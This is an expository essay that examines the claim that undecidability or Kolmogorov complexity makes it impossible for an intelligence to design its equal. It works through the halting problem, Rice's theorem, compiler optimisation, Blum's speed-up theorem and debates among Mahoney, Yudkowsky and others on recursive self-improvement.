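# Can an intelligence design its equal? Judging the claim that undecidability limits recursive self-improvement

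## The claim that no intelligence can design its equal, and the concepts needed to judge it

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system designs a more capable system, which does the same in turn. Researchers have argued since the 1960s about whether such a process could start and how far it could go. Some people say it cannot start because it is mathematically impossible for an intelligence to design another of equal or greater complexity or ability. They usually add that the task is "undecidable", a term from the theory of computation, or that some other theorem rules it out. We call this the impossibility claim. The designer is the system that designs, and the successor is the system it produces, which may be a changed version of the designer.

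### Good's argument, and the step that the claim denies

I. J. Good, a British statistician, gave the classic argument for such a process in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though often dated 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* also includes his forecast that, more probably than not, someone would build one within the twentieth century. Nobody did, so he was wrong about the timing, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

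By definition the machine designs better than people do, but it does not follow at once that it can design something better than itself. The natural reply is that people built the machine, so a designer far better than people should be able to build something better still. This is plausible, but it assumes that better designs exist and that extra skill is enough to find them. The philosopher David Chalmers made the assumption explicit, as Yampolskiy reports in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015). Chalmers argued by induction that if a system AI₀ can produce a slightly more capable AI₁, and each later system can do likewise, then after enough generations some AIₙ is superintelligent. The induction depends on a "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next system.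 Without it, the gains could shrink at every step and add up to little, as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never passes 1.

The impossibility claim concerns the single step from one system to the next. If it holds, there is no AI₁, and the question of how gains accumulate does not arise. People are intelligences too, so on a literal reading they cannot build a machine as able as themselves, and Good's first machine never appears. Anyone who expects human-level AI and wants only to rule out the intelligence explosion needs a version of the claim that applies to machines but not to people, and a reason for the difference.

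Even if the claim is false, the intelligence explosion that Good predicted does not follow. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, supposes that people can build a machine equal to a person. That machine could build another equal, and so on for ever, with no generation better than the last. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, also distinguishes "recursively self-improving" from "unboundedly self-improving". A valid proof of the impossibility claim would settle whether an explosion can happen, which is probably much of the claim's appeal. If the claim were refuted, the question would still depend on arguments about computing power, data and the pace of research. In 2015 Yampolskiy still called the question of whether any system can intentionally invent a more capable one the "fundamental open problem" of the field.

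### Where people have made the claim

The claim has no standard text and no agreed proof. People make it on mailing lists, in social media threads and in magazine articles, and they base it on different theorems.

A clear recent version of the claim is Stuart LaForge's *Runaway AI not likely* (2023), posted to the extropy-chat mailing list on 4 April. LaForge was answering the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned of a "hard takeoff", self-improvement too fast for people to respond to. LaForge's first reason is that Rice's theorem and Turing's halting problem cast "exponential recursive self-improvement in doubt". Even an AI that programs expertly, he argues, cannot predict whether each new piece of code will work as expected on all inputs or trap it in an endless loop, so it must test and debug, which takes time. He adds that since a bad rewrite might hang the system, at least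 two AIs would have to take turns improving each other and restoring each other from backup.

So far this makes self-improvement harder but still possible, since two AIs that test their rewrites and keep backups are improving themselves. LaForge then draws a much stronger conclusion, that no single AI will become superhuman at all tasks, because tradeoffs will trap it in a local maximum (a design that no small change improves). That does not follow from Rice's theorem, which has no bearing on whether getting better at one task makes an AI worse at another. His overall verdict is milder, that a hard takeoff is possible but unlikely, partly because knowledge of the world takes observation and because an AI that gathers hardware would attract attention. The post gives the undecidability intuition in plain words and does not attempt a proof.

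The intuition is older than the post. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1952 that no mind can fully explain its own workings. In a September 1996 online exchange, *Darwinian Extropy*, one participant granted that a system cannot understand itself entirely but replied that it doesn't need to, because digital evolution can find improvements that nobody understands. AI researchers called the idea of a machine that improves itself without bound the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall traces the label to decades of learning programs that did well for a while and then stalled, among them Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko. He agrees that those programs could not improve themselves without bound, but treats it as an open question whether any possible program could.

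François Chollet, an AI researcher, made a similar argument from history. Mind Matters (2018) quotes him as saying that none of the billions of human brains has designed an intelligence greater than itself, so a single brain on its own cannot. Chollet calls this a "purely empirical statement", but the evidence for it is weak because few of those people tried, and those who did mostly worked in groups, with other people's tools. Yudkowsky's answer, MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), points out that an invalid argument against an intelligence explosion remains invalid even if such an explosion is impossible, which is a useful rule whichever side one favours.

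Other writers do appeal to mathematics, but to different parts of it. In Mind Matters' *Will artificial intelligence design artificial super-intelligence?* (2019), the engineer Eric Holloway relies on the data processing inequality, which states that processing a dataset cannot increase the information it holds about some quantity. Because AI is a form of processing, Holloway argues, better AI needs more data and faster chips to process it. Transistors cannot shrink forever, so Holloway concludes that unlimited self-improvement is impossible. The argument from the inequality is mathematical, but the argument about transistors is a forecast about the chip industry, and the conclusion still allows a great deal of limited improvement. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that no one can model a complex dynamic system such as the brain in a form that runs on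 a computer. If they are right, the obstacle is specific to computers, and a designer working in another medium would not face it.

Yampolskiy, who collected many of these arguments, also tried a direct proof by contradiction. It assumes that a program R₁ cannot solve some problem, then supposes that R₁ rewrites itself and solves it. Since R₁ did the rewriting, R₁ could solve the problem after all, which contradicts the assumption. The proof fails because it uses "can" in two senses, first for what R₁ can solve as it stands and then for what it can solve given time to rewrite itself. If "can" keeps either meaning throughout, the contradiction disappears, just as there is no contradiction when a child who cannot read learns to.

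Published theorems come closer to the impossibility claim. Samuel Alexander's *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) derives a limit on design from what an idealised designer knows about its successor. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no check that always finishes can accept every change that improves a program and reject every other change. Both theorems need further assumptions to imply the impossibility claim, and judging the claim mostly means finding those assumptions.

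The opposite view also has a long history. In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby noted that people had used machines far stronger than their own muscles for over a century, and asked whether the same might be possible for intelligence.

### Programs, decision problems and the halting problem

A program is a finite text of instructions that a machine can follow. Because it is a text, another program can take it as input, as a virus scanner does. AI systems also fit this definition. Moser and colleagues treat a trained model's stored numbers and the code that runs them as one long program.

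A decision problem is a yes-or-no question asked about every member of a family of inputs, such as "Is n a prime number?" asked about the whole numbers. An algorithm decides the problem if, for every input, it stops and gives the right answer. Trying every possible divisor of n is a slow way to test whether n is prime, but it decides the problem. A decision problem is undecidable if no single algorithm answers correctly for every input.

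The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program ever stops. This is often easy. A program that prints "hello" and ends will stop, and one that adds 1 to a counter for ever will not. But a program a few lines long can search through positive whole numbers a, b and c and exponents n above 2, and stop as soon as it finds aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. That program stops only if Fermat's Last Theorem is false, so nobody could be certain that it would run for ever until Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s. Running a program for long enough will confirm that it stops, if it does, but no amount of waiting can confirm that it never will.

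Alan Turing's 1936 work established that no algorithm solves the halting problem. Suppose there were a program H that takes any program P and input x, always finishes, and correctly determines whether P stops on x. We could then use H to write a program D that takes the text of a program P and runs H to check whether P stops when given its own text as input. If H outputs "yes", D loops forever, and if H outputs "no", D stops. When D is run on its own text, it therefore stops if H says it won't and loops forever if H says it will stop. H is wrong in both cases, so no such program can exist.

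For each proposed halting checker, the construction yields only one input on which that checker fails. It doesn't show how often the checker fails on other inputs. It also doesn't yield a single program that defeats every checker, because a programmer can patch a checker with the right answer for D, although the patched checker will then have a different D of its own. Moreover, a halting checker must judge any program it is given, whereas a designer can choose to write programs that are known to halt, such as a loop that must end after a million rounds.

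The same cautions apply to Rice's theorem, which extends undecidability from halting to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. Despite his list of obstacles, Yampolskiy argued in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) that undecidable problems will stay undecidable, but a system does not have to solve them to count as superintelligent. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, works with the classical theorems in detail and does not find that they cap practical improvement either.

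### The other meaning of "undecidable"

Mathematicians also call a single statement undecidable when given axioms neither prove nor refute it. Euclid's parallel postulate, that exactly one parallel to a line passes through any point off the line, is undecidable in this sense from his other axioms. The flat plane satisfies those axioms and the postulate, while the hyperbolic plane satisfies the axioms but violates the postulate. This kind of undecidability is always relative to a list of axioms, and adding the postulate to the list removes it. The halting problem, however, cannot be solved by any algorithm, whatever axioms are added. A single yes-or-no question is never undecidable in the algorithmic sense, because either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which.

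The halting problem links the two meanings. Suppose a list of axioms covers basic arithmetic, has proofs that a computer can check, and is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. If these axioms settled every question of the form "does P stop on x?", a program could go through all possible proofs in order of length until one settled the case. That program would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so the axioms must leave some such question open. The P in that question never stops on x, because if it did, a record of its run would serve as a proof that it does. The axioms therefore cannot prove the true statement that P runs forever on x.

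Arguments about self-improvement go wrong when they mix up the two meanings of "undecidable". Suppose somebody shows that "this AI can design its equal" is undecidable from the accepted axioms of mathematics. Then the axioms do not refute the statement, so nobody can use them to prove that the AI cannot design its equal, which is the claim the result was supposed to support. Suppose instead that "is program q at least as able as program p?" is an undecidable decision problem. Then no algorithm compares every pair correctly, but a designer might still write a q that is better than p, and might even prove it for that pair. A design task produces an object rather than an answer, so anyone who calls it undecidable has to name the yes-or-no question they mean and explain why the designer must be able to answer it for every input.

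### Kolmogorov complexity

In statements of the claim, "complexity" often means Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. A million-character string that alternates 0 and 1 has low complexity, because "print 01 half a million times" is a short instruction. The first million binary digits of π look patternless, but their complexity is also low because a short program can compute them.

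A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits. So fewer than one string in a thousand has a program that saves more than ten bits, and nearly all random strings are about as complex as a string of their length can be. Changing the programming language changes a string's complexity by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages. No algorithm computes the exact complexity of every string. The measure also doesn't reflect how useful an object is, so a page of random noise scores higher than a page of working code.

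*Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, a forum post, quotes and disputes a Twitter thread that bases the impossibility claim on this measure. According to the thread, a more intelligent program predicts more of the world, so it must have higher Kolmogorov complexity. Since a program cannot output another of higher complexity than its own, it cannot output a more intelligent one. The premise about output is true, up to a small constant, for a closed system, meaning one that receives no information from outside. The premise about intelligence is much weaker. As one commenter points out, several megabytes of false data may add to a program's complexity and make its predictions worse.

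### What to ask of a proposed proof

These are the questions to put to anyone who offers a proof, in an order that deals with the meaning of the claim before its truth:

1. What does the claim state? It might cover every designer or only machines, a designer alone or one with tools and colleagues, one generation or an endless series.
2. By what measure is the successor equal or greater? Kolmogorov complexity, the range of problems a system solves and its speed can rank the same two systems differently.
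3. Must the designer be able to tell that its successor is better, or is it enough to produce one that is? The halting problem and Rice's theorem bear on telling.
4. How much does the proof assume the designer knows about the successor?
5. Would the same reasoning forbid things that exist, or constructions that mathematicians have already given, such as von Neumann's design for a machine that builds a copy of itself?
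6. If the task is possible in principle, could it still cost too much time or computation for anyone to carry out?
7. Is designing enough like running an algorithm for theorems about algorithms to apply? Designers run experiments, consult others and make lucky mistakes.
8. What have AI systems actually designed so far, and which versions of the claim can survive that record?

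## Stating the claim so that it could be proved or refuted

### A single question is never undecidable

Once "design" and "equal" have exact meanings, whether a particular AI system can design its equal is a single yes-or-no question. No such question is undecidable in the algorithmic sense, because either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" answers it correctly. Poonen (2012) makes this point in the survey *Undecidable problems*.

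Undecidability is only about whether a correct algorithm exists. A program that just prints "yes" therefore counts when "yes" is the correct answer, even though running it is no way to find anything out. The word has this meaning in Turing's theorem, so anyone who applies the theorem has to use the same definition.

Asking about more systems doesn't make the problem undecidable as long as their number is finite. *Projected Entangled Pair States* (2018), a physics paper with a short appendix on undecidability, gives the proof. For k yes-or-no questions, there are 2ᵏ possible lists of answers. For each list, there is a program that stores it and looks up the answers, and one of these programs has the right list. With three AI systems, there are eight such programs.

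The argument also covers every AI system that fits into a given amount of memory. A memory of n bits has 2ⁿ possible contents, which is a finite number, so it is decidable which of these systems can design their equals. The table would be too large for anyone to write out, but a proof that the problem takes too much time or memory to solve would not be a proof that it is undecidable.

An undecidable problem must have infinitely many cases, but a problem with infinitely many cases can still be decidable. Erickson's lecture notes *Undecidability* (2014) give an example from the binary digits of π. The problem is to decide, for any whole number n, whether the digits contain n ones in a row. Either there are runs of every length, and the answer is always yes, or there is a longest run, and the answer is yes up to its length and no beyond it. Whichever is true, some simple program gives the right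 answer for every n, so the problem is decidable, although nobody knows which program that is.

The same reasoning applies to a question close to the impossibility claim, which is whether any intelligence could ever design a system of ability at least n, for a given n. If there is a ceiling, the answer is yes for each n up to the ceiling and no above it. If there is no ceiling, the answer is always yes. Either way the problem is decidable, even if nobody knows whether there is a ceiling. People sometimes say "undecidable" to stress that nobody knows the answer, but the word doesn't mean that.

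### Four exact readings

Let m be any measure of ability, meaning a rule that gives every system a number. Treat designers and successors as programs, and let "A produces B" mean that A, when it runs, outputs the text of B. The informal claim could then mean any of these:

1. No designer A produces a B with m(B) at least m(A).
2. No algorithm decides, for every A, whether A will produce such a B.
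3. No algorithm turns every A into a B with m(B) greater than m(A).
4. No chain of ever better successors goes on for ever.

**Reading (1)** is the impossibility claim. If it were true, self-improvement would fail at the first step. A proof would have to cover every possible designer, including kinds nobody has thought of, but a single example would refute the claim. Some programs print their own text. If A is such a program, its output B is the same text as A, so m(B) = m(A) whatever m is.

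The weaker claim that no designer produces something strictly better than itself also fails as stated. A program that only prints the stored code of a strong chess engine cannot play chess, yet the engine it prints can. Most people would fairly object that this program doesn't design anything, but then the claim needs a definition of designing, and the proof has to use it. One could also restrict the claim to designers that meet some condition, as Samuel Alexander's theorem does with a condition on what the designer knows about its successor. A restricted claim can be true, but it leaves open what other designers can do.

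**Reading (2)** is the only one that literally asserts undecidability, and it is true. The proof uses the halting problem, which is known to be undecidable. Given any program P and input x, we can write a designer A that runs P on x, discards any output, and then prints its own text if P stops. A produces its equal exactly when P stops on x. An algorithm that could predict, for every designer, whether it will produce an equal would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists. The proof works for every m, because the successor is a copy of A.

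This result limits an observer who wants a method for predicting every designer, but it doesn't limit the designers themselves. In the proof just given, A succeeds whenever P stops, and infinitely many programs stop. An observer can also confirm these successes by running A and waiting, just as one can confirm that a program halts.

Reading (2) contradicts reading (1). If no designer ever produced its equal, a program that always prints "no" would decide the problem. If only finitely many designers succeeded, a program could store a list of them, answer "yes" for those and answer "no" for all the others. A proof that this problem is undecidable is therefore also a proof that infinitely many designers succeed, so it is a mistake to argue from "undecidable" to "impossible".

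**Reading (3)** is that no universal improver exists. Proving it requires showing that, for any algorithm, there is a program it fails to improve. Whether this is possible depends on m. If m is the length of a program's text, reading (3) is false, because adding a blank line improves every program. If some program has the highest possible m, reading (3) is trivially true, because no algorithm can improve that program. The interesting case is one where every program has a better one but no algorithm always finds it.

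If a universal improver existed, we could feed it its own output repeatedly, and m would rise every time. Self-improvement can still continue without one. An AI that improves itself only has to improve the programs it becomes, so its method can fail on other programs without doing harm. It can also change its method along the way.

**Reading (4)** allows successors to be better than their designers and denies only that this can continue forever. A proof has to show that m can take only finitely many values, or that each step uses up something that must run out. Limited memory is enough for a proof. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ texts of at most n bits, and no text can appear twice in a chain where m always rises, so every chain ends. But for n = 1,000 this bound is about 10³⁰¹ generations, which is too high to matter to anyone who fears or hopes for an intelligence explosion. Refuting reading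 (4) wouldn't establish much either, because gains that continue forever can still add up to very little. Reading (4) doesn't address how high m gets, which is what matters for self-improvement.

### The full employment theorem

Two theorems about improving programs are examples of precise results in this area. The first concerns compilers, which translate programs from the language people write into one a machine can run. An optimising compiler also tries to make the translated program smaller or faster without changing what it does. A perfect size-optimising compiler would turn every program into the smallest program with the same behaviour.

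No such compiler can exist. Suppose we had one and wanted to know whether a program P stops on input x. We write a program Q that takes no input, runs P on x and suppresses anything that P would print. If P never stops, Q does nothing for ever, and the smallest program that does nothing for ever is a very short loop that anyone can recognise. So we compile Q and look at the result. If it is the loop, P never stops on x, and if it is anything else, P does stop. The compiler would thus solve the halting problem. (If several loops are equally short, we check against a list of them.)

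Undecidability rules out a perfect compiler, and it also guarantees that every actual compiler can be improved. Ward (2001) proves this in *Re*, a reply on the newsgroup comp.compilers. For any correct compiler C that always finishes, there must be some program P that never stops but that C does not reduce to the simplest infinite loop, since otherwise C would solve the halting problem. A new compiler C′ can compare its input with P, output the loop if they match, and otherwise do whatever C does. C′ is better than C on P and just as good on every other program. (The post has "halting" at one point where the proof needs "non-halting", but the error is easy to correct.) Programmers call this result the "full employment theorem for compiler writers", because the work of improving compilers can never be complete.

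Ward's proof doesn't show how to find P, but Turing's construction does. Let D be a program that runs C on D's own text. D stops if the result is the loop, and otherwise runs for ever and prints nothing. If C turned D into the loop, D would stop while its translation ran for ever, which is impossible because a correct compiler never changes what a program does. So C does not turn D into the loop, and D runs for ever. D is therefore a program that C fails to optimise, and anyone who has the text of C can write D down.

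An algorithm can therefore do the work that the theorem guarantees. It can take any correct compiler, write the matching D, add the patch, and repeat with the patched compiler. If we rank one compiler above another when it does at least as well on every program and better on some, then reading (3) is false for compilers and the improvements never end.

Here undecidability is the reason improvement never ends, which is a problem for the view that it forbids endless improvement. But the improvements are nearly worthless. Each patch deals with one program that does nothing and that nobody would want to compile. After a million patches, users would notice only that the compiler had become longer and slower. Whether endless improvement is worth anything depends on the ranking, and this one counts trivial gains as full improvements.

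### Blum's speed-up theorem

An algorithm can find each successive improvement to a compiler. The computer scientist Manuel Blum discovered a case where the improvements exist and can be enormous, but no algorithm reliably finds them.

Blum's theorem of 1967 starts from any computable function R, however fast it grows. For each such R there is a computable function f that has no fastest program, even roughly. Given any program for f, there is a second program for f such that

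R(T′(x)) ≤ T(x) for all but finitely many inputs x,

where T(x) is the number of steps that the first program takes on x and T′(x) the number that the second takes. Van Emde Boas (1975), in *Ten Years of Speedup*, states the theorem in this form. If R is exponential, then any program that takes t(n) steps has a rival that takes about log t(n), which is the example in *Favorite Theorems* (2005). The second program has a rival of its own, and so on without end.

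The theorem holds for memory as well as time, and for any other measure of resource use that meets two conditions. The measure must have a value for a program and an input exactly when the program stops on that input, and an algorithm must be able to check whether that value equals a given number.

The words "all but finitely many" matter because on any single input the speed-ups run out after a few rounds. Suppose a program takes 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ steps on some input. A logarithmic speed-up reduces this to 65,536 steps, and further speed-ups reduce it to 16, 4, 2 and finally 1. Later speed-ups must therefore take effect only on larger and larger inputs. Van Emde Boas remarks that a program that becomes faster only on inputs beyond 10¹⁰⁰⁰ is worthless for practical computing.

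We can see from the proof why the faster programs are hard to find. It builds f from a list of all programs, each with a time limit, and the limits are most generous near the top. To compute f(x), we go down the list as far as program number x. Whenever a program finishes on x within its limit, we choose f(x) to differ from its output and cross that program off. A program crossed off for being too fast gives the wrong value for f on that input, so any correct program for f must be slow.

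Most of the work in computing f goes into checking the programs at the top of the list, because their limits are the longest. But each program is crossed off at most once, so after the last crossing-off among the first u programs, they no longer need to be checked. A program that skips these checks and stores the early values of f in a table is therefore much faster, and a larger u makes it faster still.

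It is hard to know how long the table must be. It has to reach past the last crossing-off among the first u programs, but some of those programs will never be crossed off, and there is no way to tell in advance which. Van Emde Boas reports that newcomers often miss this and think the proof constructs the faster program, when it only shows that one exists.

Instead of the table, a program can store how many of the first u programs will ever be crossed off. Once it has seen that many crossed off, it stops checking the first u. The number lies between 0 and u, so the faster program is one of u + 1 candidates that anybody could write down, each wrong on at most u inputs. A designer that picked a candidate at random would have at least a 1/(u + 1) chance of picking the right one, though it might never know that it had.

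So far this shows only that one method of finding faster programs fails. Blum proved in 1971 that if R is large enough, then for any computable f, no algorithm, however clever, turns every program for f into a program for f that is faster by R. A review of *On recursive bounds for the exceptional values in speed-up* (1994) similarly describes the original theorem as one where you cannot obtain the faster machine from the slower.

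Blum had already asserted this in 1967, but his reasoning was mistaken. He had proved only that no algorithm can list programs for f so that every program for f has a much faster one on the list. (If there were such a list, one could run its programs in parallel and get a program that none of them beats by much.) It doesn't follow that no algorithm finds speed-ups, because to get such a list from a speed-up algorithm, one would have to apply it to all the programs for f, and no algorithm can list those. According to van Emde Boas, Blum admitted the error and gave a correct proof in the 1971 paper.

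This is an instance of reading (3), with m as speed at computing f. A faster program for f always exists, but no algorithm can produce one from every given program. Of the results discussed so far, it is the best model for someone who wants to prove a limit on self-improvement. It is still much weaker than the impossibility claim, since each algorithm must fail on some program for f but may succeed on many others.

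The barrier also depends on requiring the new program to be correct on every input. In the same 1971 paper, Blum showed that if finitely many wrong values are acceptable, then for large enough R there is an algorithm that finds the speed-ups whenever every program for f has one. The new program looks for a faster method while it runs, and gives only finitely many wrong answers before it finds one. Engineers often accept weaker guarantees than this, although the number of wrong answers could still be very large.

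One can also ask only that the new program be much faster on infinitely many inputs. Blum and Marques worked out when an algorithm can always achieve this. Their condition covers programs that recognise the theorems of arithmetic, or of most other undecidable theories that mathematicians care about. So an algorithm can turn any such program into one that is vastly faster on infinitely many theorems and nowhere much slower. This algorithm is a kind of universal improver for theorem-proving, but the theorems on which it helps may have proofs so long that nobody could use the faster program on them either.

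It is also unclear how often Blum's barrier arises outside examples built for the purpose. Blum proved that some problems do not allow much speed-up, and programmers already have methods for sorting a list that are close to the best possible. Van Emde Boas thought it highly unlikely that the sets built for the speed-up theorem would encode an interesting theory. A reader's comment under *Favorite Theorems* gives a more natural example of something similar, the multiplication of matrices (grids of numbers). Coppersmith and Winograd proved that within one large family of methods for this task, no single method reaches the best possible rate. Their result resembles Blum's theorem in that there is no best program, but it does not imply that an algorithm cannot find the better ones.

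Nobody has shown that designing an AI is like computing one of Blum's functions. To prove a similar result about AI, one would have to define a measure of ability as exact as a count of steps, then show that no algorithm can reliably increase ability by that measure.

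## Choosing a measure of complexity

All four readings of the claim contain a measure m, and anyone trying to prove the claim has to choose one. Kolmogorov complexity is the obvious candidate, because a closed system cannot gain much of it. The strongest argument that uses it has the same two premises as the Twitter thread described earlier: a closed designer's successors are never appreciably more complex than the designer, and a more able system must be more complex. The first premise is a theorem with a short proof, so the argument depends on the second.

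### How much complexity a closed program can gain

Let P₁ be a program that takes no input and uses no random numbers. When it runs, it prints the text of a program P₂, which prints P₃, and so on. Write K(P) for the Kolmogorov complexity of P. After n rewrites the result is Pₙ₊₁, and to limit its complexity we only need to find one short program that prints it. This one has three parts:

1. the shortest program that prints P₁, which takes K(P₁) bits
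2. the number n
3. an instruction to run P₁, then run whatever it prints, and so on for n runs, and print the last result.

The instruction is the same for every P₁ and n, so its length is a constant c. Therefore

K(Pₙ₊₁) ≤ K(P₁) + (bits needed to write n) + c.

In binary, n takes about log₂ n bits, and a few more bits must mark where the number ends. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) uses a code that needs at most log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n + 1 bits. A million rewrites therefore add 19.93 bits for the number and 9.63 to mark its end, or about 29.6 bits in total, plus the constant. Thirty bits is less than four characters of text. Even 10¹⁰⁰ rewrites add only about 350 bits.

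We could also have bounded each rewrite separately. A single rewrite adds at most a constant, so the bound for a million rewrites would be a million times that constant. The loop gives a much tighter bound because it includes the constant only once.

People often state the theorem without the logarithm, which makes it false. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, a post to the SL4 mailing list, Mahoney (2008) argued against recursive self-improvement on the grounds that a Turing machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity (another name for Kolmogorov complexity). Thomas McCabe's reply in the same thread (2008) quotes a counterexample by Peter de Blanc. Suppose machine 1 prints a copy of itself with the model number increased by one, and each descendant does the same. There are infinitely many descendants, all different, but only finitely many machines are no more complex than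 machine 1, so some descendant must be more complex. The parent of the first such descendant is no more complex than machine 1, so it has printed a machine more complex than itself. In this chain the logarithmic limit is nearly exact, since most numbers have no description much shorter than their digits.

### Mahoney's self-improving programs

In September 2008 Mahoney announced a "rather trivial" self-improving program, along with a draft paper that tried to define recursive self-improvement rigorously. Yampolskiy reports the paper's definitions. A goal is a rule that gives every possible output a score. A program has the goal if its score never falls when it gets more time, and always rises again given enough time. One program improves on another if both have the goal and the first scores higher at some time limit, subject to a condition on longer limits. A self-improving program prints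 a successor that improves on it, which in turn prints a better one, and so on forever.

Such programs are easy to write. Let the goal be to print a large number, and let program i print i times its time limit. When asked for a successor, it prints its own text with i increased by 1. Every program in this chain prints a larger number than the one before it once the time limit is long enough for both to finish.

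Mahoney proved that the complexity of the nth program in such a chain grows no faster than log n. According to Yampolskiy, this implies that self-improving systems are possible in theory but could gain very little knowledge in practice. "Knowledge" here has to mean information that nobody could compute from the first program. By that standard, a system that derived every theorem of arithmetic from the axioms would have learned almost nothing. But the score can rise without limit, so Mahoney's analysis is evidence against the impossibility claim if m is the score.

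When a list member objected that programs and data are not really different, Mahoney agreed, and conceded in *A model of RSI* (2008) that under his definitions a self-rewriting program is no different from a simple program that does better with more time. He was right, because a fixed program can run the whole chain internally. The logarithmic limit applies to any closed computation, whether or not the program rewrites itself.

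Mahoney also wanted "self-improvement" to exclude any use of information that was not available at the start. He therefore ruled out machine learning, human education and evolution, though he counted books on how to write books. Such books presumably contain lessons learned from experience, so it isn't clear that they pass the test. With this restriction, the theorem applies to everything that counts as self-improvement, but it has no bearing on an AI that trains its successor on data, which is the case most people are worried about.

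### Does more ability need more complexity?

In a 2023 Twitter thread, @atroyn argued that a better predictor must be more complex. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* answers that thread. @atroyn's argument supposes that a program p₁ has complexity k₁. If a simpler program could predict the world equally well, then k₁ would not have been the minimum, which is a contradiction.

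The error concerns k₁, which is the length of the shortest program that behaves exactly as p₁ does, including its mistakes. A program that behaves differently can be both shorter and better. One commenter compares two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. The first stores a hundred measured points and draws straight lines between them. The second computes a parabola from the starting position, velocity and the Moon's gravity. The second program is shorter and gives better predictions.

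The post makes the same point about reasoners in general. An ideal reasoner follows a rule that a fairly short program can implement, at least approximately. A poor reasoner departs from the rule in its own irregular way, and a program that reproduces it has to specify every departure. A reasoner can therefore be almost arbitrarily complex and still worse than a simple one, with random noise as the extreme case. The post accepts that a successor will be no more complex than its designer but treats this as unimportant.

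Some commenters read the argument more charitably, as assuming that p₁ is the shortest program that predicts at least as well as p₁ does. A better predictor p₂ also meets that standard, so it cannot be shorter than p₁. But p₂ may be as long as p₁, or longer by less than the constant that a single rewrite can add, and then nothing prevents p₁ from printing it. The assumption is also unrealistic. As another commenter notes, the first self-improving AI that people write is unlikely to be the shortest program at its level, and any unnecessary length leaves room for a better program of the same length or shorter.

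McCabe gives a simpler example from hardware. A billion PCs can do vastly more than one PC, but they are not vastly more complex, because "a billion of these" is a short description.

### Yudkowsky's closed civilisation

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Complexity and Intelligence*, accepts that closed systems do not gain complexity but argues that this hardly matters. Suppose a program simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ organisms, one estimate of how many have ever lived on Earth, and prints the winner of a competition among them. The winner may have a very intricate biology, but it is no more complex than the program that describes the competition. The losers are nearly as simple, because adding a serial number of about 160 bits to the program is enough to specify any of them. A few million random changes to the organisms would add far more complexity than the simulated evolution did.

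The essay then describes a hypothetical 400-bit program that simulates a universe, given unlimited time and memory. Life evolves there, spreads across galaxies and does science for an extremely long time. The whole civilisation has a complexity of at most 400 bits. A single mind within it can have a much higher complexity, because a program that prints only that mind has to specify where in the universe to find it. Kolmogorov complexity can therefore rank one citizen far above the whole civilisation, so it is not a sensible measure of ability.

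Several commenters doubted that so few bits could describe a universe, because its starting state or quantum randomness might take many more. Nobody has a 400-bit program known to produce a civilisation, but the argument requires only that some fairly short program produces something very capable.

Another commenter objected to the word "complexity" itself. A short program can search all possible proofs until it finds one of Fermat's Last Theorem, so that proof has very low Kolmogorov complexity, though mathematicians would still call it extremely complicated. Yudkowsky also thinks the word misleads people, and the objection is just as damaging to the impossibility claim. Someone who says that nothing can design a thing "as complex as itself" is probably picturing many parts that work together, and the theorem behind the claim is not about that.

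Another form of the argument uses the halting problem. A program that solves the halting problem for all programs of up to N bits must itself have a complexity of roughly N or more. Yudkowsky calls it a non sequitur to conclude that a system has to take in complexity from outside in order to solve harder problems. Complexity is necessary for such a solver but not sufficient, since a system that takes in "a bucket of random bits" becomes more complex without solving anything new.

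But Yudkowsky went too far when he added that he would "drop dead of shock" if a Turing machine with 500 states solved the halting problem for all machines with up to 50. (The number of states is a rough measure of a machine's size.) A commenter showed that such a machine exists. The argument is simplest for programs measured in bits. Of all the programs of up to N bits that eventually stop, one runs the longest. The solver stores that program and runs it alongside any other program of up to N bits. If the other program is still running when the stored one stops, it will never stop. The solver therefore needs only N bits plus a constant. The result for machine states is weaker but still refutes Yudkowsky's remark.

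Yudkowsky conceded the point but replied that even a superintelligence would have no reasonable way to obtain that particular machine. Similarly, there is no reasonable way to obtain the faster programs in Blum's speed-up theorem.

Yudkowsky held that a closed system with unlimited memory could learn as much mathematics as an open one, because it could simulate every possible experience and its own reaction to each. He made an exception for a magical environment, such as one where a light in the sky flashes correct answers to the halting problem, but the system would have to be built to trust the light. One commenter replied that we could get some reason to trust it by asking about programs that search for a proof and halt only if a given bit of the proof is 1. We could then assemble the proof from the answers and check it.

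Other commenters pointed out that real systems have limited computing power. A proof can be easy to check but very hard to find, so an outsider who supplies one may teach a system something it could not have worked out in the time available. Yudkowsky answered that the discussion assumed unlimited computing power. That reply is fair for the essay, but the assumption makes the theorem about closed systems of little use for predicting what actual machines can do.

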